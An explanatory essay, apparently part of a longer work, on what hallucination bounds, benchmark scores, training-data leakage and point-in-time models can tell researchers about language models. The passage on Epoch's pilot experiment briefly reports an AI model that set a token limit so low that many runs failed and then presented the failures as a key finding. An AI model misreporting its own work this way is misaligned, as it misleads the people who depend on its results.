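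Errors limit breadth more severely. Algorithms can still guarantee partial coverage with finitely many errors, but with infinitely many, even at a vanishing rate, there are lists for which no algorithm can guarantee any positive share. Mehrotra and colleagues recover partial breadth by restricting the order of presentation. If the string revealed at step $n$, when valid, is always among the first $Mn$ strings of $K$ in a fixed order from easy to hard, an algorithm can cover a share close to $1/(2M)$. They take this as a sign that showing easier examples first, a common practice in training, may help models cope with errors in web text. However, the condition that the error rate vanishes is hard to apply to an actual training set, because it describes an infinite stream, and any finite collection of web pages could be the start of a stream that meets it.

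### A lower bound on false statements

Another line of work studies how often a model that predicts text well must say something false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. In its idealised setting, each training document contains at most one such statement, every statement in the training data is true, and the documents are drawn independently from a fixed source. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a document from the source contains statement $y$, and $g(y)$ the probability that the model's output does. The model's hallucination rate is $g(H)$, where $H$ is the set of false statements.

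The theorem concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A text generator is calibrated if, for each probability $z$, the statements it produces with probability $z$ have an average probability of $z$ under the source.

Suppose the source produces A and C with probability 0.4 each, B with probability 0.2, and the false statement D never. The training data includes A and C but not B. A model that can't tell B from D might produce A and C with probability 0.4 each and B and D with probability 0.1 each. It is calibrated, because B and D average 0.1 under the source, and it states a falsehood 10% of the time. With 99 false statements in place of D, the model would divide the 0.2 among a hundred statements and state a falsehood 19.8% of the time. So when falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, the hallucination rate of a calibrated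 model is close to the total probability of the true statements missing from its training data.

Nobody can observe that probability directly, but there is a standard estimate from the 1950s, the Good–Turing estimator. It is the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents $n$. Call this share $\hat\mu$. If many facts have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

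$$g(H)\;\ge\;\hat\mu-\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)-\frac{3\rho}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)$ measures miscalibration on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\rho$ is an upper limit on the number of facts per falsehood. The last term allows for error in the estimate.

The first row of the table shows the result for a million documents, 200,000 facts that occur once, 100,000 falsehoods for every fact, a miscalibration of 0.02 and $\delta=0.01$. Each of the other rows changes one of these numbers.

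| Case | Share seen once | Miscalibration | Facts-per-falsehood term | Sampling term | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.171 |
| Miscalibration of 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.003 | 0.006 | below zero |
| 1,000 documents | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.196 | below zero |
| 364 falsehoods per fact | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.824 | 0.006 | below zero |

In the starting case, the model must state falsehoods in at least 17% of its outputs. In the other three cases, the theorem gives no information. The bound can't be much higher in general, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is at most $\hat\mu$. This model mixes memorised facts with random unseen statements.

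### Prompts and "I don't know"

The last row of the table describes birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A later theorem, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), handles birthdays better by adding prompts and counting "I don't know" as a valid response. A model that generates only valid responses could also be used to test validity, by accepting the responses to which it gives a high enough probability. If no such test can be accurate, the model must generate some errors.

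For arbitrary facts, let $\hat s$ be the number of prompts that have an answer in the training data exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. With probability at least 99%, the error rate is at least

$$\hat s-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\kappa,$$

where $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt and $\kappa$ is a calibration error. For birthdays, $2/E$ is only 0.005. With $\hat s=0.2$ and $\kappa=0$, the bound is about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for a hundred million.

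The calibration error here is simpler than in the 2023 theorem. For all responses whose probability under the model is above a certain threshold, it compares their total probability under the model with their total under the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make the difference small, because if the totals differed, training could easily improve the model's predictions by multiplying the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor and rescaling.

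Post-training doesn't always preserve calibration. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to a common view. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise returns "I don't know" makes no errors, but is badly calibrated. They think hallucinations persist after post-training largely because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so any guess that might be right is the better choice.

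### Which facts are arbitrary?

Both bounds depend on the assumption that the training data contain no clue as to which unseen statements are true. This is reasonable for facts such as what a stranger ate for lunch, but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rules and correctly state an inequality that nobody has written down. Kalai and Vempala exclude such facts. They also note that references to books and articles usually occur many times in the training data, so the theorem does not explain why models invent references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. They suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause.

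Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the framework defines a fact as any statement the source could produce, so if the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that would never appear there counts as a hallucination. They also ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. Within the framework, it can do so only if it also stops making statements absent from its training data. If at most one unseen statement in a million is true, any model that sometimes makes unseen statements also makes false ones, with probability at least 99.9999%.

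Das and Srivastava tested the connection on simple models that predict each word from the few before it, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and machine judges decided whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts the judges rejected closely followed the share absent from the training data. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that it is unclear whether this holds for modern language models. Feedback about truth might also let a model say new things with fewer errors.

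### From the training algorithm to one text generator

All these theorems constrain training algorithms. Each fixes a method for turning texts into models and covers either every possible target language or a random draw of the world and the training data. An applied study conditions on $T=t$ and uses one text generator. The 99% in the 2025 bound is a probability over the draw of facts and training examples, so a particular commercial model could be in the other 1%.

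A user also can't usually calculate the bound. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that simple statistics of the training data are enough to estimate the hallucination rate of a sufficiently calibrated model. But users of commercial models rarely have those data, and the vector $t$ would not be enough, because it leaves out repetitions. According to Kalai and colleagues, an auditor can easily estimate $\kappa$ by comparing training samples with generated ones, but the auditor needs both the samples and the model's probabilities.

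Even with full access, whether a bound is informative would depend on the question. Suppose a researcher asks a base model (one with no post-training) who sponsored each of many obscure bills that its training data mention only once. Each bill has hundreds of possible wrong names, so if the sponsors are close to arbitrary and the training set is large, the researcher should expect invented names. If the question is whether a bill passed, there is only one wrong answer, so $2/E$ equals 2 and the bound is below zero. A bill's topic isn't an arbitrary fact, because the model can work it out from the description in the prompt, so the bound doesn't apply to topic labels.

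## Do benchmark scores show how a model will do on a new task?

The theorems about training algorithms don't give the error rate of one commercial model on one collection of bills, so a researcher has to estimate that rate from the model's outputs. Developers and outside testers already publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Whether a researcher can rely on those scores instead of running a new test depends on the kind of claim the researcher wants to make.

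### What outputs can establish

A single output can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, such as inventing a sponsor for a bill. Because most deployed models sample their tokens, one such output shows only that the behaviour's probability is above zero. Estimating how often it happens takes many more calls.

To estimate an average, the researcher needs a random sample. Suppose someone draws 400 bills at random from the Congressional Bills Project, and the model's topic label matches the experts' label for 360 of them. The standard error is

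$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{400}}=0.015,$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. The model's accuracy over the whole database is therefore 90%, plus or minus about three percentage points. This calculation needs no assumption about how the model works, only a random draw of bills.

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many bills. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show that an auditor faces the same scaling even with the model owner's help. Their auditor checks the owner's claim about an average. Let $g$ be the gap between the largest error in the claim that the auditor will tolerate and the smallest one that the auditor must catch. Unless the average is close to 0 or 1, the auditor needs on the order of $1/g^2$ fresh samples, but can grade only about $1/g$ outputs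 and leave the rest to the owner. For a gap of one percentage point, that means roughly 10,000 samples, of which the auditor grades about 100, up to constant factors. If the auditor's and owner's scores differ by $\kappa$ on average, the usable gap in the protocol shrinks to $g-2\kappa$, so an average disagreement of one point reduces a gap of five points to three.

The interval applies only to the population the researcher sampled. A sample of 40,000 bills from Congress would narrow it to 0.3 points either way, but it still wouldn't apply to bills from state legislatures, which may use different wording.

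Claims about every input are even harder to verify. For example, no finite number of successful tests proves that a model's label never depends on the order in which the prompt lists the topics, and a single counterexample refutes it. A long run of successes does limit how common failures can be.

A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's own population of questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that scores 95% on a random sample of questions from AP exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. The model should score about 95% on another random sample of AP questions. This inference holds only if the questions were drawn at random from a larger pool and were not in the model's training data. Many benchmark developers wrote or collected their questions without random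 sampling.

### Carrying a score to another task

The mildest extra assumption is that the new task contains the same kinds of item in different proportions, and that the model's accuracy on each kind stays the same. Suppose a model labels 95% of short bill descriptions correctly and 60% of long ones. It would score 91.5% on a benchmark where 90% of the descriptions are short, but 77.5% on a new collection with equal numbers of each. Calculating the new score requires separate benchmark results for short and long descriptions, not just the overall score.

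Most people who cite a benchmark assume that a model that scores well on it will also do well on other problems in the subject. They expect this because a person who does very well in AP chemistry, for example, can usually handle many other chemistry problems. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig and colleagues call this anthropomorphic generalization. They cite 2024 work by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, and by Dreyfuss and Raux, as evidence that people predict a model's performance across tasks with much the same rules of thumb they use for other people.

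Mancoridis and colleagues worked out when that would be justified. An interpretation of a concept, such as the haiku (a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables), is a function that marks every relevant string as valid or invalid. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. The set $\mathcal F_h$ contains the interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions for which $f^*$ is the only interpretation in $\mathcal F_h$ that answers them all correctly.

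For example, suppose there are ten poems, and people hold only three views of haiku: the correct one, a mistaken 5-8-5 rule, and the belief that any three-line poem counts. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone, because only people with the correct view reject it. But there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ ways to mark ten poems as valid or invalid. If a model could mark them in any of these ways, the right answer on that one poem would still leave 512 possibilities, 511 of which are wrong about at least one other poem.

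An exam therefore works on people because their misunderstandings are few and predictable. It works equally well on language models if they misunderstand only in ways that people do. When a model answers a keystone correctly but has the wrong interpretation, Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the facades of Potemkin villages.

They then measured how common this is. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, write an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The examples to classify included poems from competitions held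 after the models' training cutoffs, game-theory examples by economics doctoral students, and Reddit posts that behavioural scientists had labelled.

The models got about 27% of the classifications wrong (guessing would get 50% wrong), and failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then wrote lines that didn't follow it. When asked, it correctly said that the lines didn't rhyme.

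So a model's score on definitions was a poor guide to its score on uses. It is less clear whether this sets models apart from people, because the comparison assumes that a person who can define a concept can apply it, and students sometimes recite definitions they can't use. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that one definition may be too little evidence of understanding. They simulated stricter tests that also required several correct classifications, and found that models that passed were only modestly more likely to answer ten further questions correctly. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, since a model with 95% accuracy on each question would do so only about 60% of the time if its errors were independent. They also give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make.

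Their second method needs no human graders. A model that has correctly answered a question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, writes related questions and answers them, then grades its own answers in separate calls. It also writes some slightly wrong answers on purpose, to catch a grader that approves everything. If a grade conflicts with whether the answer was meant to be right or wrong, the model has made a mistake in either answering or grading. The method misses an error when the model tries to answer correctly, gets it wrong, and then grades the answer as correct, so Mancoridis and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound. Conflicts occurred in about 31% of cases. Some may come from careless slips or ambiguous questions, so I read the figure as a measure of unreliability more than of misunderstanding.

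Consistency on one test didn't carry over to another either. When the models wrote an example of a concept and later had to classify it, o3-mini contradicted itself less than 2% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. But on the related MMLU questions, o3-mini had conflicts in 33% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 18%.

### Inferring a map from outputs

The errors might still be noise around a sound internal picture of how things work, which researchers call a world model. We could expect a model that has one to do well on any task that depends on it, including tasks absent from every benchmark. Ludwig and colleagues describe two studies in which Keyon Vafa and others looked for world models in settings where the truth is known. In the first, from 2024, they trained a sequence model on turn-by-turn directions from 12.6 million New York taxi rides and tested whether its outputs were consistent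 with a correct street map.

A simpler example is a city with one street and 100 corners, numbered from west to east. A car starts at corner 1 and moves one corner east or west at each step.

1. Describe each corner by the moves that can follow. From corner 2 the car can go west once but not twice, while from corner 3 it can go west twice. Every corner has its own set of possible continuations, so the sets can stand in for the corners.
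2. Find the continuations that the model allows after a given route, for example those in which every move gets a probability above some threshold. This takes log probabilities or many repeated calls.
3. Compare two routes to the same corner. "East" and "east, east, west" both end at corner 2, so a model with the right map allows the same continuations after both. If it doesn't, its implicit map splits one corner into two.
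4. Compare routes to different corners. "West, west" should be allowed after a route to corner 3 but not after a route to corner 2. If the model treats them alike, its map merges two corners into one.
5. Repeat this for many routes, draw the streets that the model's allowed moves imply, and compare the drawing with the real map.

The idea of describing places by their continuations comes from a theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode. They proved in the 1950s that the smallest machine that can recognise the valid sequences has exactly one state for each distinct set of continuations.

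A model can predict the next move accurately and still have the wrong map. A program that always allowed both directions would be right at 98 of the 100 corners without keeping track of the car's position. It would also pass the comparison in step 3, and only step 4 would expose it. The taxi model similarly predicted the next turn with high accuracy, but the map reconstructed from it looked nothing like Manhattan's street grid.

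The 2025 study applied the question to planetary orbits. An undisturbed planet moves in an ellipse, so a program that fits an ellipse to past positions can forecast the next ones as well as a program that calculates gravity. The two programs perform differently on other tasks, such as calculating the force on the planet. According to Ludwig and colleagues, the trained model forecast positions accurately but relied on task-specific shortcuts instead of Newton's law, and the shortcuts failed outside its training distribution. Advanced reasoning models of the time showed similar failures.

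Both studies show that accurate prediction doesn't prove a model has a world model. They mainly concern models trained on a single kind of data, so they don't show that large commercial models lack one. The test also needs a known truth to compare with, such as a street map or a physical law. No such truth exists for what makes a bill a health bill, so a researcher who uses a model to label bills can't use this test to justify trusting the labels.

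### Older failures and current models

Ludwig and colleagues also list examples of brittleness from 2023 and 2024. One model could reliably calculate $(9/5)x+32$, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not $(7/5)x+31$. Some models failed when the options in a multiple-choice question changed order, and others could program with lists numbered from 0 but not from 1. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" could not answer that B is A.

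The arithmetic failure is a poor description of the best models in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the model has helped to solve long-standing open problems. These results don't strictly prove that it can also handle an easy task like $(7/5)x+31$, but anyone can check this with a few dozen prompts. The failure on reversed facts concerns which questions a model can answer after training on a sentence. It has less to do with difficulty, so skill in mathematics is weak evidence that it has gone away.

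Current models do much worse on some kinds of work than their benchmark scores might suggest. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 of its own tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A model's score is the share of rubric items its output meets, and the rubric contains the standards Epoch applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the highest score, 65%.

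Hong and colleagues count 65% of the outputs as failures because they would have rejected or returned them if an employee had submitted them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The models in the study did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended tasks that called for judgement. Benchmarks contain more of the clearly defined tasks because these are easier to grade.

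Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are level on that index and only three points apart on the index of another tester, Artificial Analysis. The October leaders were also close on Epoch's index, and they scored the same on the work tasks.

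Equal scores don't show that two models are equally good at the work, because an average over a few tasks is imprecise. If the difference between two models' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference over 11 tasks, the number used in October, would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. Scores also depend on which tasks are chosen. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, although the model did badly at software engineering.

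An overall index can hide such differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on Epoch's index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A researcher who needs a model to write code would therefore do better to look at the software score.

Even two sets of tasks with the same stated purpose can rank models differently. GDPval is a benchmark of professional work across 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, compares scores on the public version with scores on its own held-out extension:

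| Model | Public version | Held-out extension | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 moves from last place on the public version to first on the extension. The extension may be harder, which would explain why every score falls but not why the order changes. Developers may also have tuned some models towards the public tasks. The other four models are within 1.5 points of one another on the public version, and a difference that small is mostly noise unless a benchmark has thousands of tasks.

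### The case for benchmarks

Ludwig and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably predict a language model's errors. This is right if a prediction must hold for every function consistent with the benchmark scores, but it is too pessimistic about average performance, because developers build only a few of those functions and their models tend to improve at many tasks together.

The Remote Labor Index, for example, measures the share of freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animations, that a model completes at least as well as a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best result at launch was 2.5%. Later, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Fable 5 also ranks above Opus 4.8 on the held-out tasks in Mercor's extension, whereas Opus 4.8 ranks higher on the public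 version of GDPval. The held-out tasks therefore ranked these two models in the same order as the freelance projects did, but Fable 5 scored 65% on the held-out tasks and 15.8% on the freelance projects.

One can make this kind of prediction explicit by treating models, instead of questions, as the sample. For each earlier model $j$, let $x_j$ be its benchmark score and $y_j$ its score on the task of interest, and fit a line

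$$y_j=a+b\,x_j+e_j,$$

where $e_j$ is the part of the task score that the benchmark doesn't predict. The line then gives a forecast for a new model from its benchmark score alone. The assumption is that the new model resembles the earlier ones. That assumption fails if its developer trained specifically for the benchmark, which raises $x$ without raising $y$ by the usual amount.

Such a forecast can work well across generations of models but poorly among the current leaders. Suppose that $b=1$ and that $e_j$ has a standard deviation of five points. If the benchmark scores of all models have a standard deviation of ten points, their correlation with the task scores is $10/\sqrt{10^2+5^2}$, or about 0.89. Among the leading models, whose benchmark scores might have a standard deviation of only two points, the correlation falls to $2/\sqrt{2^2+5^2}$, or about 0.37. The relation between benchmark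 and task is the same in both groups, but the leaders' benchmark scores are so close together that $e_j$ accounts for most of the variation in their task scores.

Forecasts also improve when the benchmark's questions are close to the task. In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) fine-tuned 100 copies of a small model, half of them on data that included politics, and tried to tell the two halves apart by their responses. Questions about politics worked much better than questions on unrelated topics. In their theory, if two groups of models differ in one respect and a share $\rho$ of the available questions do not reveal the difference, the chance that $m$ random questions all miss it is $\rho^m$. With $\rho=0.9$, that is 12% for 20 questions and 0.5% for 50. With $\rho=1$ it stays at 100%, so if no question on a mathematics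 exam bears on bill topics, adding more such questions won't make the exam informative about them.

For a study of bills, published scores are therefore most useful for choosing a few candidate models. The researcher can then grade each candidate on the same random sample of the study's own bills. On a sample of 400 bills, a model that is right 90% of the time will usually score higher than one that is right 85% of the time, but a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

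## When does overlap with the training data spoil a prediction study?

A researcher can avoid relying on benchmark scores by grading a model on the study's own bills, but the developer may have trained the model on some of those bills or on reports of what happened to them. The model may then do better on the sample than on other bills. Training leakage is overlap between the training data and the evaluation sample that makes measured performance differ from performance on the target population, the texts the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about. Not all overlap has this effect, and in *Large Language Models*, Ludwig and colleagues derive a formula for when it does.

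### The leakage formula

Write $\ell_r=\ell(Y_r,m(r;t))$ for the model's loss on text piece $r$, and $n$ for the expected size of the researcher's sample. The formula uses three probabilities from the research context $Q$:

- $q_r^D$ is the probability that the researcher samples $r$.
- $q_r^T(t_r)$ is the probability that the researcher assigns to the actual training status of $r$. If $r$ was in the training data, this is the probability that it was there. If it wasn't, this is the probability that it was absent.
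- $q_r^{T|D}(t_r)$ is the same probability given that $r$ is in the researcher's sample.

The average loss on the target population is $\frac1n\sum_r q_r^D\,\ell_r$. In a large sample, the measured average instead approaches

$$\frac1n\sum_{r\in\mathcal R} Q(D_r=1\mid T_r=t_r)\,\ell_r,$$

because the developer has already fixed the training data. Only the training status of $r$ itself appears in the condition, since the framework treats different strings as independent. By Bayes' rule,

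$$Q(D_r=1\mid T_r=t_r)=q_r^D\,\lambda_r,\qquad \lambda_r=\frac{q_r^{T|D}(t_r)}{q_r^T(t_r)}.$$

Subtracting one average from the other gives

$$\text{measured loss}-\text{true loss}=\frac1n\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}q_r^D\,(\lambda_r-1)\,\ell_r.$$

This is Lemma 1 of Ludwig and colleagues, apart from the division by $n$. They state in Proposition 1 that the measured loss generalises to the target population if and only if the sum is zero.

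The ratio $\lambda_r$ compares the researcher's belief about a text's training status with and without the knowledge that the text is in the sample. If that knowledge doesn't change the belief, the ratio is 1 and the text adds nothing to the bias. The weighted average of $\lambda_r$ is always 1 because the expected sample size doesn't depend on the training data. The right-hand side is therefore a weighted covariance between $\lambda_r$ and the loss.

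Ludwig and colleagues treat this as omitted-variable bias, a common problem in regression. For example, a study of schooling and earnings that ignores family income gives a biased answer if family income is related to both. Here, the omitted variable is whether the model saw the text in training. It biases the measured loss only if it is related both to which texts the researcher sampled and to how well the model performs on them.

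Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.1 on texts in its training data and 0.4 on others. The training data included half of the target population but 80% of the researcher's sample, which came from a popular online archive. The measured loss is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.4=0.16$, while the true loss for the population is $0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.4=0.25$.

The formula gives the same difference. Suppose each text has a 0.5 probability of being in the training data, which rises to 0.8 if the text is in the sample. Then $\lambda_r$ is $0.8/0.5=1.6$ for texts in the training data and $0.2/0.5=0.4$ for the rest. Averaging $(\lambda_r-1)\ell_r$ over the two halves of the population gives $0.5\times0.6\times0.1-0.5\times0.6\times0.4=-0.09$.

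Proposition 1 requires less than the paper's introduction suggests, which describes the requirement as no overlap. If half of the sample had been in the training data, as in the population, the measured loss would have been 0.25, which is correct. If the loss were 0.3 both on text in the training data and on text outside it, the measured loss would be 0.3 regardless of the overlap.

Researchers can rarely assume equal losses, though, because a conclusion has to hold for every text generator in the guarantee, and a published test score rules out few functions that do better on familiar texts. Without direct evidence about the losses, they need a study design that makes $\lambda_r$ equal to 1 for every text.

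### Outcomes that reach the model through other texts

The formula accounts only for whether $r$ itself was in the training data. But the training data might include a newspaper report that a bill passed even if it doesn't include the bill's description. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) study this indirect leakage in backtests, where a model forecasts past events as of some earlier date. Texts written after that date but before the end of training can contain information about the outcome even if they don't include the forecasting question.

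Their model of the effect is simple. Let $P_0$ be the forecast the model would make from legitimate information, and let $Y$ be the outcome, 1 or 0. Leaked information moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the outcome:

$$P=(1-w)P_0+wY.$$

If leakage moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way from $P_0$ to the outcome $Y$, the squared error falls from $(P_0-Y)^2$ to $(1-w)^2(P_0-Y)^2$. For example, if the model would have given a bill a 20% chance of passing without leakage and the bill passed, the squared error would have been $0.8^2=0.64$. With $w=0.5$, the forecast rises to 60% and the error falls by 75%, to 0.16.

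Zhang and Stadie then tested this by planting leaks. They further trained two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens, except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes in one copy's data and omitted them in the other's. With one document per question, the copy trained on the outcomes had an average squared error about 0.01 lower than the other's, and with 64 documents per question it was 0.063 lower. The copies did not differ significantly on questions without planted documents. At 64 documents, the advantage ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

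Leakage would matter most for the few bills that pass, because those outcomes are the surprising ones. It can matter even when $\lambda_r=1$ for every description. The measured loss would then be correct for past bills, whose outcomes the press has reported, but it would underestimate the loss on bills that Congress has not yet considered.

### Four designs

Ludwig and colleagues give four designs that meet their condition. The table shows the loss each would produce in the example if the model's loss is still 0.1 on texts it saw in training and 0.4 on all others. The first row shows the flawed sample from the archive.

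| Sample | Share seen in training | Measured loss | Texts the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular archive | 80% | 0.16 | The archive at most |
| Texts published after the model's release | 0% | 0.40 | New texts from that period |
| Confidential texts | 0% | 0.40 | That confidential collection |
| Random draw from a known corpus | 50% | 0.25 | The corpus |
| The complete corpus | 50% | 0.25 | The corpus |

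**Texts published after a fixed model's release.** Documents published after an open-weight model's weights were released can't be in its training data. Sampling them doesn't change that, so $\lambda_r=1$. This is the best design for claims about future documents, and it also ensures that the training data contains no reports of outcomes that occurred after the release.

Researchers then have to wait for the outcomes, and stopping too early can introduce another bias. Most unsuccessful bills never get a vote and fail only when the two-year Congress ends. A researcher who includes only bills whose outcome is known after six months will therefore collect mostly bills that passed.

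*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with questions that have no answer yet. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a 2025 test could include the question only if the answer was "no". A model with access to the test date can deduce the answer without forecasting. In one published dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for the same reason.

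The result also applies only to a model of a particular age. A model tested on bills from the six months after its release may do worse on new bills two years later, when its knowledge of politics is out of date.

**Confidential texts.** Ludwig and colleagues give the example of predicting pretrial release from administrative case notes. A developer can't have collected notes from the web if they were never published, so again $\lambda_r=1$. The researcher has to show that the notes stayed private, including that no one pasted them into a commercial chatbot whose operator trains on conversations. The paper cites an estimate that researchers may have leaked 263 benchmarks to OpenAI through its chat interface or API.

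The outcomes may have been published even if the notes stayed private. If a local newspaper named a defendant and reported the release, a model trained on the article could predict the decision from the name. The design is therefore safest when both the text and the outcome are confidential.

Suppose a researcher has every economics paper published between 2000 and 2020 and wants to predict citations from abstracts. If the researcher samples these papers at random, whether a paper is in the sample is unrelated to whether the developer trained on it. Ludwig and colleagues compare this with a randomised experiment, where random assignment prevents confounding.

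The result is valid for that corpus and that model, including memorised items, but not for papers that economists have yet to write. In the example, the random draw correctly measures a loss of 0.25 on the corpus, but the loss on new texts would be 0.40.

The bill study in the same paper shows how easy it is to confuse these two targets. GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House for 91.2% of 10,000 sampled bills, and whether it would pass the Senate for 92.5%. Ludwig and colleagues attribute this accuracy to bill texts in the training data, and the model could complete some descriptions word for word. But because the sample was random, their own condition holds for the database, so the percentages are unbiased estimates of GPT-4o's accuracy on the database's bills from those years. Always answering "no" would have scored slightly higher, at 92.6% and 94.0%, so the accuracy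 alone is no evidence that GPT-4o recalled any outcomes.

A researcher who has every bill from 1973 to 2016 and wants only to describe those bills has the complete population and doesn't sample. Every $q_r^D$ is 1, so $\lambda_r$ is 1, and the average loss is exact for those bills.

That fact is harder to interpret. Ludwig and colleagues suggest using such a study to describe which features of the text predict passage. But if the model forecasts a bill's success because it has memorized the vote, we can learn little about the wording from its low loss. The same objection applies to the random draw. Both designs correctly measure how well the model predicts outcomes in the corpus, but neither shows that its predictions come from the text in the prompt.

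### Models with a training date

Waiting for new outcomes is impractical for a historian, or for an economist who needs several recessions in the sample. They can instead use a point-in-time model, which is trained only on text from before a chosen date. A model trained on text up to the end of 2013 can forecast what happens to the bills of 2014, and a researcher can check those forecasts today because the outcomes are already known.

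One early series is Suproteem Sarkar's StoriesLM (2024). According to Luo, Shinnick and colleagues in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), its models have 110 million parameters, were trained on digitised newspapers and have cutoffs between 1900 and 1963. In *Time Machine GPT* (2024), Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues released a series for forecasting. He, Lv and colleagues followed with ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025). These have yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trains such models on Polish text from before 1918.

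The newer series are larger. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve separate models of 1.3 billion parameters, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They selected web pages by the date a crawler copied them, which keeps out everything copied after the cutoff, although a page may be much older than its copy. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) covers the same years with models of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on as many as a trillion tokens.

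Kelly and colleagues conclude that avoiding later text costs "very little" capability. Their own results show a larger cost on some tests:

| Model | Later text excluded? | Average of seven tests | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, 2024 version | Yes | 48.9% | 43.9% | 52.5% |
| Kelly and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, 2024 version | Yes | 58.1% | 72.2% | 54.4% |
| LLaMA-7B | No | 66.1% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
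| Gemma-3-4B | No | 69.2% | 76.0% | 81.8% |

The new model almost matches the others on HellaSwag, which tests how well a model picks the sensible continuation of a passage. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it is 27 points behind Gemma-3-4B. Gemma-3-4B is a small model, so the gap to the leading commercial models must be wider. Some of the gap is due to smaller budgets rather than the date limit, since the twelve models of Yan and colleagues have similar scores whatever their cutoff year.

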